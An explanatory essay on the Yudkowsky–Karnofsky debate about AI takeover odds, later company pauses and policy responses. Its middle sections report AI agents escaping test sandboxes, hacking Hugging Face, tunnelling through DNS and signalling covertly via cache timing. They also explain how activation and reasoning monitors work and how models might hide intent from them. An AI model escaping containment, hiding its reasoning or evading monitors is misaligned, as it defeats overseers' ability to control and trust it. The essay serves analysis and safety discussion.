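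Either human control or AI takeover can look like the unlikely outcome, depending on what a person counts. Few of the goals an AI could possibly have would leave people in charge, but takeover is also only one of many ways the coming decades could go. Neither count gives a probability, because developers don't draw an AI's goals at random. Readers discussed this under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, which revisits Yudkowsky's June 2022 list of arguments for doom. One reader had taken talk of a vast space of possible minds to mean that AI goals would be spread evenly across it, and objected that training on human examples clearly doesn't work like that. Another replied that the "orthogonality thesis", a standard claim in the field, is only that a mind of any intelligence could have any goal, which leaves open what goal a particular kind of training will produce.

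One reader of Karnofsky's post agreed that the burden of proof was on the pessimists, but thought the optimistic default was weak. The reader argued that people who introduce revolutionary technology have almost never shown much foresight about its long-term effects. The examples were social media companies, which made comparatively few efforts to limit the harm they might do to society, and the food industry, which did no better on obesity. The reader thought humanity had never really been in control of technological progress, so a good future would require a radical change for the better, and getting that by luck seemed "far-fetched". The reader concluded that the right starting point was at least moderate pessimism.

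These examples support the claim about foresight, but they are weaker evidence about takeover, because people could still regulate social media or change what they ate. The reader also had a higher standard for success than Karnofsky did. If people stayed in control but managed AI badly, that would be a success by the standard in Karnofsky's post, but the reader would call it a failure.

Another reader looked at how other species have fared under human dominance. Some species closely related to humans died out, pigs and chickens suffer on farms, rats do well without anyone intending it, and house cats live comfortably. The reader called this a low-quality way to estimate the odds. Someone in the same discussion warned of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits it. The reader who had argued for moderate pessimism also doubted that such comparisons could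 tell anyone much. That reader thought arguments about how hard alignment is and how fast AI will improve should count for much more, and that probably no researcher knew enough about either to be very confident.

A burden of proof can also apply to actions rather than beliefs. Duncan Sabien, who worked for MIRI, found it very strange that critics of such a powerful technology must make an airtight case that it is dangerous, while nobody has to make an airtight case that it is a good idea. Vanessa Kosoy made a similar argument in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, imagining a company that plans to set off a supernova near the solar system and promises to direct the blast away from Earth, using a theory nobody understands. People would object without waiting for proof of disaster. This is a convincing rule about what to permit, but it gives no reason to think disaster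 is nearly certain, and someone who puts the chance of AI takeover at 20% can accept the rule in full.

Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI appears to have replied to Karnofsky's post directly. The closest thing to a reply is MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), published the following month. It claims, each "as a strong default", that AI able to do science and engineering at a human level won't value human survival for its own sake, that AI without that value will want to kill everyone if it can, and that developers will soon make it capable enough to do so. MIRI expected this unless there were breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination. Karnofsky had a similar future without such breakthroughs in mind, so each side treated its own forecast as the strong default under almost the same conditions.

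MIRI had good reason to be confident about capability. It listed several advantages AI could have over people, such as speed and mathematical ability, and thought any one of them would be enough. But the overall conclusion depends on all three claims. If each has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 73%. That leaves a 27% chance that at least one is false, well above Karnofsky's 10%. To bring that chance below 10%, each claim would need to be more than about 96.5% likely, or the three would have to be strongly linked.

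### Which way the errors point

Yudkowsky repeated his rocket comparison on a podcast in early 2023. He said he was certainly wrong about something, but that it would be surprising if a mistake in people's first rocket made it go "twice as high, on half the fuel". Kosoy considered this important, arguing that when people aim at a narrow target, things they don't know about reduce their chance of hitting it. Karnofsky instead saw uncertainty as a reason for hope. He argued that if the arguments for doom might be wrong, some probability has to go to futures in which they are, and he thought many of those futures could turn out well.

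Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose a pessimistic model gives humanity a 1% chance of survival. A person who trusts the model to some degree should combine that 1% with the chance of survival if the model is wrong:

overall chance = trust × 1% + (1 − trust) × chance if the model is wrong

| Trust in the model | Overall, if survival is 50% where the model is wrong | Overall, if survival is 5% where the model is wrong |
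|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 5.9% | 1.4% |
| 70% | 15.7% | 2.2% |

In the middle column, the overall chance passes 10% once trust falls below about 82%, but in the last column it never passes 5%, even with no trust in the model. To reach Karnofsky's odds, a person therefore has to doubt the pessimistic model and also think the chances would be fairly good if it were wrong. Karnofsky could imagine being 70% confident in Soares's view, and at that level of trust the overall chances under the two assumptions differ by a factor of about seven.

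Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, thought Yudkowsky was wrong about which way errors should shift the odds. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he argued that Yudkowsky is more like an outside critic of the rocket than the engineer in the rocket story. An engineer gives reasons the rocket will fly, so finding a mistake in them should lower everyone's confidence. The critic gives reasons the rocket is doomed, so if he is wrong about rockets, the chance of a successful flight should go up.

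Pope could think of only one way Yudkowsky's view would make sense. Yudkowsky would have to believe that humanity's chance of surviving was something like one in a million before he considered any evidence, and that the evidence he had since found raised it to one in 10,000. In that case, a mistake in his reasoning might well be bad news. Pope noted that Yudkowsky doesn't usually describe his arguments this way.

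In another discussion of the analogy, a commenter explained how a critic might become too gloomy. Someone planning a spacecraft can foresee that the heat of re-entry will destroy it but not that somebody will invent better heat-resistant tiles. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky was probably making a narrower claim, that people rarely solve a technical problem without noticing it. Edison thought hard about which filament to use in his light bulb, and tungsten still took decades to replace his choice. The reply is a fair challenge to the parts of Karnofsky's story in which ordinary training happens to produce safe systems. It is weaker against the parts in which companies work on accurate feedback or red-teaming for commercial reasons, because those companies are deliberately looking for a solution.

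Yudkowsky could be right that most surprises will be bad, and Pope could also be right that evidence against Yudkowsky's arguments should make people more hopeful. A consistent estimate equals the average of the estimates a person expects to hold later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone gives humanity a 1% chance of survival, with a 90% chance of bad news that would lower the estimate to 0.5% and a 10% chance of good news that would raise it to 5.5%. The average is still 1%, because the good surprises are nine times as large as the bad ones but only a ninth as common. Yudkowsky partly acknowledged this in the April post, where he wrote that good Bayesians (people who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability) would already have allowed for the coming bad news. They can't then lower their estimate a second time for the same news.

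Yudkowsky's past predictions give some evidence about how far to trust his model. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critique of his record published after the April post, says that at each stage of his career, his work seemed to rest on some dramatic and confident belief about technology, and that the older beliefs turned out to be wrong. Pope gave a more specific example. While arguing that complicated ideas rarely work on the first try, Yudkowsky had assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method for training AI to create images, must have needed a lot of fixing. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said they worked within a day.

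This is a reason to trust Yudkowsky's model less, but it doesn't show that the world is safer than he thinks. If powerful AI is easier to build than he expected, it may arrive sooner and leave less time to make it safe. Pope argued that we can estimate how hard alignment research will be from how hard machine-learning research is in general. That is plausible where researchers can test their methods, but less so where a test would require an AI that could seize power.

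### What to make of a plan that could work

Karnofsky admitted that his story lacked a security mindset and that readers could easily think of ways for each part to fail. Yudkowsky's rule of thumb is that a plan that looks 40% likely to work in an untested field has no chance in practice, and by that standard most of Karnofsky's story would fail.

The important question is whether the discount goes all the way to zero. Suppose three safety measures each look 40% likely to be enough and, for illustration, that they succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one works is then about 78%. If their real chance is only 10% each, that figure falls to 27%, and it would drop to 10% only if each had a real chance of about 3.5%. So Karnofsky could accept a very severe discount and keep his estimate, as long as the measures don't all fail for the same reason, such as an AI that behaves well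 until it can safely take over.

The size of the discount also affects what people should work on. Karnofsky described a common attitude in the field that humanity is finished without a miracle, so almost nothing matters except buying time and finding unexpectedly brilliant people with great ideas. If ordinary plans have some chance, computer security, clear communication and a good reputation with regulators are worth working on too. He found it strange to assume that revolutionary intellectual work is the "whole game" for almost any goal. He also suspected, though he disliked making the accusation, that this attitude appeals to people who would rather do such work than deal with public relations.

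Yudkowsky justified his discount by comparing alignment to rocket prototyping and computer security. In security, opponents look for the one weakness the designer missed, so a system that seems sound often isn't. Pope objected that most fields are not like this, and that a model in training doesn't have opponents the way a computer system does. He also argued that machine-learning systems are more forgiving than rockets, since engineers can often swap one component for another without breaking the system. These are good objections as long as the model is not working against its developers. If training produces an AI that wants to deceive them, they do have an opponent. Whether the comparison with security applies therefore depends on whether training would produce such an AI, which the two sides dispute.

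Karnofsky relied instead on the observation that most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" from up close. His examples were organisations he had helped build, the eradication of smallpox, and recent advances in solar power, which he thought owed a lot to subsidies. He also mentioned that, for whatever reason, nobody had set off a nuclear weapon outside a test since 1945.

Karnofsky's examples show that messy efforts can succeed, which is a sound reply to anyone who concludes from the mess that failure is certain. But he picked ventures that succeeded, so his examples don't show how often messy efforts succeed. Failed ventures usually look messy too. If 95% of both successes and failures look messy, then seeing a mess shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the odds.

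They also come from fields that allow mistakes. Health workers who missed a smallpox outbreak could go back and contain it, and manufacturers could improve solar panels over many generations. The nuclear record is a closer match, because one mistake could have been disastrous, but it is a single case and Karnofsky didn't claim to be able to explain it.

Rocketry allows repeated attempts as well. *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2* draws on a 2023 SpaceX launch that ended in an explosion, after which the company prepared to try again. A commenter there objected that nothing has ever had to be perfect the first time, so examples of people learning from failure can't show what happens when they get only one chance. The history of rocketry gives some support to the idea that first attempts often fail. But if a rocket programme had to end with its first explosion, its prospects would be much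 worse than the history of successful programmes suggests. Neither analogy, then, shows how much people can learn about alignment before a failure becomes irreversible.

### Christiano on learning before the critical attempt

Paul Christiano had addressed that question in June 2022, nine months before Karnofsky's post, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky's list of arguments for doom. Karnofsky later said that conversations with Christiano and Carl Shulman, another researcher, had influenced his own views a great deal.

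Christiano accepted much of the gloomy picture. He wrote that people normally solve technical problems by trying things and fixing what fails. But companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He also thought no existing plan was very likely to work without a lot of revision. In 2019 he had thought there was an even chance that humanity would rise to a challenge of this kind, and COVID-19 made him less confident.

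Christiano's main disagreement concerned two claims he thought Yudkowsky conflated. He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, meaning the first time a failure could be irreversible. But he rejected the claim that experiments and failures before then can teach them nothing about alignment, because researchers can study small-scale examples of misaligned AI and see whether their methods for inspecting a model work. He thought the lack of pressure to solve the problem made it vastly harder for institutions but had a much smaller effect on the science.

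He therefore had his own position on all three assumptions. On the burden of proof, he thought people mostly didn't know how hard alignment was, because society had put very little effort into it and MIRI's failure to solve a problem was weak evidence that nobody could. On the direction of error, he expected a good deal of humanity's chance of survival to come from worlds where the problem is easier than the cases he studied. But he shared Yudkowsky's objection to convenient assumptions, because he thought people would probably guess wrongly about what makes alignment easy.

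As for untested plans, Christiano objected to rejecting a whole line of research because one version has a flaw. Future researchers will choose the details, and they only need to find one version that works. He noticed that Yudkowsky readily applied this reasoning to AI, assuming that a clever system would find some way to cause trouble, but was much less willing to apply it to the people trying to stop that system. Christiano also doubted that worlds where humanity survives have the kind of plan Yudkowsky was looking for.

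Yudkowsky seems to answer the point about experiments in a comment under Kosoy's review, where the commenter treats her description of Yudkowsky as a description of himself and objects to it. He says he isn't assuming that people must solve the problem without any trials. He thinks that even with some safe trials on weaker systems, the guess they must finally make about a dangerous one is still "impossibly hard". He wants humanity to stop and find ways to increase human intelligence before going further. So the two men agree that people can run experiments on weaker systems, but disagree about how much they would learn about stronger ones. Kosoy expected the experiments to teach researchers something, but worried that they wouldn't learn enough in time unless AI development stopped.

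*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, by a writer who is not an alignment researcher, concludes that four years of progress fit Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano had expected early powerful systems to learn from small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects alongside people, which is roughly how companies came to train and use them. If progress continues in small steps, the writer argues, developers only need a method that carries over from each model to the next, which they can improve each time, rather than one that carries over from a weak model straight to a superintelligence.

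Commenters disputed both the scoring and the conclusions drawn from it. One said that Christiano had lost a bet about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad and now gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, which he defined as output doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Another argued that danger may not grow steadily with ability. Several models in a row could seem harmless under the same safety methods, and then a slightly stronger one could fake its test results, tamper with the training of its successors and escape.

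## Warning signs and what AI companies do about them

Yudkowsky's April post makes a forecast concrete enough to compare with events. In it, researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks manage, at best, to give a highly speculative warning that a system in training might be planning to deceive its operators. Managers ask what to do, and the researchers have no answer, because noticing such a plan doesn't tell anyone how to build a system without one. The managers carry on because they can't be sure the warning is right, rival projects are close behind, and nothing would help anyway if the gloomy prophecies are true. "Pretty soon that troublesome error signal will vanish", Yudkowsky wrote. If DeepMind and Anthropic did back off, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world about a year later.

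Yudkowsky had described similar scenes in the months before, and *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity* collects them from MIRI's transcripts. In one, the operators see an AI avoiding some actions they would recognise as bad, and are pleased with it. With "unrealistic amounts of dignity", they would instead back off and try to align the system, but they would fail, and then they or somebody else would go ahead. In another, the operators train away the visible signs of plotting and conclude that the training worked. He thought a pause would take better behaviour than people were likely to show, and that it wouldn't save anyone.

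Karnofsky hoped a clear warning could achieve more by moving governments to act. In 2026 several companies received warnings that were hard to ignore, so both views can be compared with how people responded.

### What the companies saw

In July 2026 OpenAI described the behaviour of a new model that could work towards one objective for a long time. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

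The same month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. OpenAI (2026) later explained that the evaluation had given the agents no direct internet access. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced, on 21 July, that its models were responsible. Similar break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google, all during cybersecurity tests, soon came to light, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

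METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal its answer key.

People could see that something was wrong without interpreting a neural network. The evidence was much firmer than the speculative warning Yudkowsky expected, but it showed a different problem. METR's finding suggests that the agents would act recklessly to understand a test, which is close to the reward hacking researchers had already studied, whereas Yudkowsky forecast a system that plans against the people who run it. Managers can treat reckless agents as a security fault and improve security, which is most of what OpenAI went on to do.

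OpenAI admitted in its technical report on the attack that, with hindsight, some earlier signs could have led to a faster response.

### How well monitoring works

Yudkowsky doubted that tools for interpreting neural networks would keep up with the newest systems. He imagined a team whose method fails because the latest model stores its numbers in a slightly different format and nobody has time to adapt it. He was too pessimistic about this, at least for simple detectors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. The classifiers pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down.

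OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. Before the attack, it had not applied its monitoring to every run in which models used tools.

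An incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) describes an agent whose task was to identify the author of a blog post from clues. When its search tool gave no useful results, the agent found that the DNS service, which looks up internet addresses, was forwarding queries to the outside world. It used this to send questions to a public chatbot.

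The monitoring system flagged the behaviour in under 15 minutes, and a person began to review it soon afterwards. But the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room to fix this. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), it prevents further output from a job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and no research job can run if Control Room itself goes down. Control Room still needs a person or a monitor to trigger the stop.

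Monitors that read a model's written reasoning have a weakness that is harder to fix, which is that they can miss what the model leaves out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. The company measures this "monitorability" during training and before release. It has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

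This makes the disappearance of warning signs the hardest part of Yudkowsky's forecast to check. In August OpenAI said it was applying its alignment techniques at more stages of training, partly to discourage models from being deceptive or exploiting flawed tests. If the monitors then raise fewer alarms, the model may be behaving better, or it may have stopped writing down what it is doing. The model that Golechha and colleagues penalised for drifting from its original behaviour was a small example of the second case. Researchers can look for concealment by other means, but they can't tell from the number of alarms alone which explanation is right.

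### What the companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic responded with several pauses and delays.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | Stated reason | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity abilities | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
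| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | The agent that reached the internet through DNS | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour, and more time to meet safety standards | Halted by 28 September, and still an example of a model held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Higher standards of security and alignment, with no incident behind the decision | At least six weeks, from November to January |

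Anthropic also announced at the end of August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

During the September pause, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of agents try to escape its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents also communicated by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI fixed many of these flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

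OpenAI resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The models now train on a stored copy of web pages, without live internet access. OpenAI plans to keep this restriction until better safeguards justify lifting it, but hasn't described those safeguards. Outside checks continued after the restart, and in late October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

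The pauses are evidence against Yudkowsky's forecast. Someone who took the April post as a guide to how companies behave would have expected OpenAI to patch the most embarrassing hole and keep training. OpenAI's managers had the same excuses as the managers in his story, including competitors close behind, but they stopped twice in three months and held back a finished product. OpenAI said the security work had been very costly and had delayed its research, and there is little reason to doubt that.

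But the forecast also says nobody will know how to remove the danger, and the restart fits that well. Most of the fixes OpenAI has described concern containment, meaning where a model can go and how fast staff can shut it down. In November the company wrote that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, so it depended heavily on security. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before training resumed, argues that developers should produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk used in the aviation and nuclear industries, but OpenAI called that standard an "aspirational north star".

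How much this matters depends on which systems the sandbox has to contain. A well-tested sandbox could help developers get useful work out of the roughly human-level systems in Karnofsky's story, even if nobody has solved alignment. The agents that tested OpenAI's sandbox were about as capable as the models inside it, so the result is reassuring about those models but much less so about the next ones. Yudkowsky was thinking of systems that people could no longer contain, and an 11-day pause to repair the network would help very little with those.

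The shelved release also looks less significant because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November, about seven weeks after it halted the earlier version. OpenAI may have fixed the earlier problem, but outsiders have little way to check. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) cites an Axios report that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said unreleased models had become harder to control in internal tests, and that some might never be released. Keeping such a model inside a company removes only some of the danger, since the July attack came from a model that OpenAI had never meant to release.

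### Whether competitors wait

Yudkowsky guessed in 2021 that a rival would be three months to two years behind the leader, and his guess has held up well. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

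If the lead over China is six to twelve months, OpenAI's 11-day pause used up 3% to 6% of it, and Anthropic's six-week delay will use up 12% to 23%. These are upper estimates, because neither company stopped all its research. So nobody has yet had to choose between stopping and keeping the lead over China, the harder choice that Yudkowsky's forecast is about. The lead over other American companies is shorter, and the pressure from competitors is already visible. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's pause began.

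Anthropic had also changed its own rules because of competition. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, the company once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It removed that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The managers in Yudkowsky's story reason much the same way, but Anthropic put the reasoning into its policy before any particular warning arrived.

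Nine months later, the company delayed its next model without waiting for anyone else. Amodei said it would extend the delay if it was dissatisfied with its progress by January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' capabilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time.

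Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, with an exemption for safety work. The wait limits recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference between Anthropic's wait and his proposal to pressure from investors and competitors.

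A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody can check the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the real one. Anthropic first disclosed the delay in a prospectus filed on 26 October, when it was about to list its shares. Since a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, the blogger accepts that something was delayed. The blogger's better objection is that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. OpenAI likewise decides alone when its safety work is good enough to end a pause.

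### Asking governments to set the pace

Many people in the AI industry now agree with Yudkowsky about competition, though not necessarily about the odds of survival. Roughly 1,300 employees of AI companies, including chief scientists and co-founders from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduces it in full in *Import AI 467*. The signatories said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask it to use them.

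Amodei went further in a September essay. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

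In its response, the US government was more open to independent evaluation than to slowing AI development. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment of safety controls. Around the same time, Trump said he would never "stifle" AI. His administration also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

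In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR, and presented this as part of its commitments under the accord. Another of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That last gap is serious because a company under pressure to restart its training may also be tempted to relax those rules.

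California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

These reactions partly bear out Karnofsky's hope. The first public demonstrations of danger led to a national accord within about ten weeks and helped persuade the heads of leading companies to advocate limits on their own industry. No federal law had followed by the end of November, when Amodei was still asking Congress for one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed adjustable limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, but left open who would enforce them.

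Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing the race. This plan accounts for Yudkowsky's point about competitors, but it relies on a degree of coordination between governments that he dismissed as implausible in 2021.

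## Reception of the exchange and the authors' later positions

Karnofsky argued that his disagreement with Yudkowsky affects what people who worry about AI should work on. He described two "headspaces". In the first, only extra time and brilliant new ideas can save humanity. In the second, which was his own, humanity might be doomed even if its efforts go as well as anyone could reasonably expect, and might be fine even if they go about as badly as possible. On this view, anything that improves humanity's odds a little is worth doing.

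The second headspace leads to a longer and less pleasant list of jobs, many of which require contacts and knowledge of current AI systems as well as research talent. Karnofsky admitted that much of this work, such as looking after a reputation, is ugly and involves trade-offs with no clear answer. He thought it might even be right to do some things that damage the community's ability to work out what is true, or that risk making the danger worse. Yudkowsky would probably object to the first kind, since he thought people can only coordinate if they can treat each other's words as evidence.

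Karnofsky's suspicion that the first headspace is a self-serving excuse to avoid public relations doesn't fit MIRI very well, though it may be true of some people. According to Bensinger, MIRI's leaders already placed some of their remaining hope in candid conversation, and Yudkowsky had argued for plain talk in the April post.

One could make the same accusation against Karnofsky. He had spent his career building and funding organisations, the sort of work that people in his headspace value, and he later joined Anthropic, which his wife had co-founded. 80,000 Hours notes that this gives him a large financial stake in the company. He wrote that he would enjoy work based on the first headspace at least as much, and that not feeling doomed was nice but no big deal to him. People can have selfish reasons for believing something true, so no one can tell from either man's motives whether ordinary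 work can prevent an AI takeover.

Telling people that luck might be enough could also make them complacent. Karnofsky wrote that his post was "not meant to make anyone relax", but that caveat only helps if readers remember it as well as the title.

### How readers received the two posts

LessWrong members vote posts up or down, and in a yearly review they also vote on older posts that they have had time to think about. The table shows how four posts from the 2022 debate did.

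| Post | Score | Comments | Place in the 2022 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's June list of arguments for doom | 905 | 701 | 1st |
| Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post | 338 | 545 | 2nd |
| Christiano's reply to the June list | 887 | 220 | 3rd |
| Ladish's "play to your outs" | 279 | 60 | Not on the list |

The April post drew unusually many comments for its score. It had 1.6 comments per point, compared with about 0.8 for the June list and 0.25 for Christiano's reply. Twenty-five posts from 2022 scored higher, but of the 50 highest-scoring posts that year, only the June list had more comments.

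According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, members published 5,330 posts that year. To reach the final vote, a post needed at least two preliminary votes and then at least one written review, and only 168 qualified. Voters could mark a post as good, important or extremely important. The April post's second place therefore shows that many voters considered it important, though they may not have agreed with it. Voters ranked Christiano's criticisms of Yudkowsky third.

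Karnofsky's reply doesn't appear among the 214 posts in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*. His discussion with Soares came 39th, and another of his posts, on practical ways to reduce AI risk, came 184th. Yudkowsky's March 2023 call to shut down AI development came sixth. The reply clearly made less of an impression on LessWrong than the post it answered, but its absence from the list is weak evidence about its quality, since Ladish's post missed the 2022 list despite a respectable score, apparently because nobody reviewed it.

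Besides the reader who argued for moderate pessimism, several commenters examined particular steps in Karnofsky's story. One questioned whether it would be enough for aligned AIs to outnumber misaligned ones, because a single rogue system might launch a self-replicating space probe that nobody could catch. Another replied that a missile could catch the probe, since the missile wouldn't have to slow down to survive its arrival. This commenter added that an AI able to build such a probe and get it onto a rocket unnoticed would already have defeated any safety plan based on monitoring. This second point is a fair limit on Karnofsky's argument, because the aligned AIs can respond only to what they detect.

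The reader who favored moderate pessimism also doubted that a slow takeoff would be safer. With more time, more groups would use AI for their own purposes, and coordination might get harder. A fast takeoff would at least give somebody very great abilities early, which could help if humanity had never really been in control of its history.

In a later exchange, one commenter argued that events had favored Karnofsky's view. Language models had learned a great deal about human values from ordinary text, and the commenter thought people on LessWrong had overestimated the need for insights and underestimated the need for engineering. The commenter proposed training AI on large, carefully chosen collections of invented examples of human values, so that it adopts those values before it can deceive anyone.

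Another participant agreed that the basics were simple, suggesting that a manual for alien zookeepers on keeping humans alive might need only one long chapter. But a model can know what makes people happy without caring about it, and a model that learns from human text picks up ambition and competitiveness along with kindness. The participant pointed to dictators as evidence of what humans do with unchecked power. Few dictators have governed well, though it is unclear how much power corrupts people and how much it attracts those who were already ruthless.

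The first commenter accepted that an AI running all of society would need to care about people more than most humans care about distant strangers. So the argument supports Karnofsky's first stage more than his second. A roughly human-level AI with fairly ordinary human motives might do useful work under supervision, but the same motives might be disastrous in a superintelligence.

Later writers have mostly used Yudkowsky's phrase for its advice rather than its forecast. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* presents the advice as a way around people's tendency to do nothing when they care about a goal but see no decent chance of reaching it, even if one option is clearly better than the rest. They may stay in bed or spend a technology salary on short-term pleasures. The writer thought that changing one's psychology would be best, but very hard.

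Readers also cited the post's rules of conduct. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's 2023 article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, people debated his proposal that governments should be willing to attack a rogue data centre to enforce a treaty. One commenter thought such treaties might be necessary, but warned that this didn't permit individuals to take other extreme actions. The commenter directed readers to the questions and answers in the April post.

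### MIRI's turn to policy and the public

MIRI had lost confidence in its technical work before the April post. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In early 2024 the organisation announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research, a shift it had begun in 2023. It sought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If governments were not ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to later stop a dangerous project or the whole field.

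This was a change from 2021, when Yudkowsky called the problem technical because he thought sufficient coordination was implausible. MIRI said it had become less hopeful about finding technical solutions in time and more hopeful about persuading people. GPT-4 was more impressive than some MIRI staff had expected. The public had also reacted more sensibly than MIRI had feared, and Yudkowsky's article was the most-read page on *Time*'s website for a week. At a US Senate forum on AI, the majority leader opened by asking participants for their probability of doom.

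MIRI now thought the situation looked "a little less bleak" than a year earlier. It still considered the policy effort very unlikely to save humanity, but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. The April post says to choose between projects in this way. MIRI took up public relations work when it seemed more promising than research, which is a good reason to doubt that its pessimism was an excuse to avoid that work.

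Yet MIRI's plan stays close to Karnofsky's first headspace. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a halt to give people time to enhance human cognition, for example by "uploading" (running a human mind on a computer). The enhanced people would then work on alignment. MIRI had come to value communication mainly because it might secure that time. One commenter on the announcement thought uploading was many decades away and dangerous AI only a few years away. If so, a halt would have to last for decades to serve its purpose.

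One MIRI staff member disagreed with the change, writing in a footnote that research was the organisation's real strength and that technical arguments aimed at government advisers and company leaders would do more good than public campaigning. A reader feared that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from technical work.

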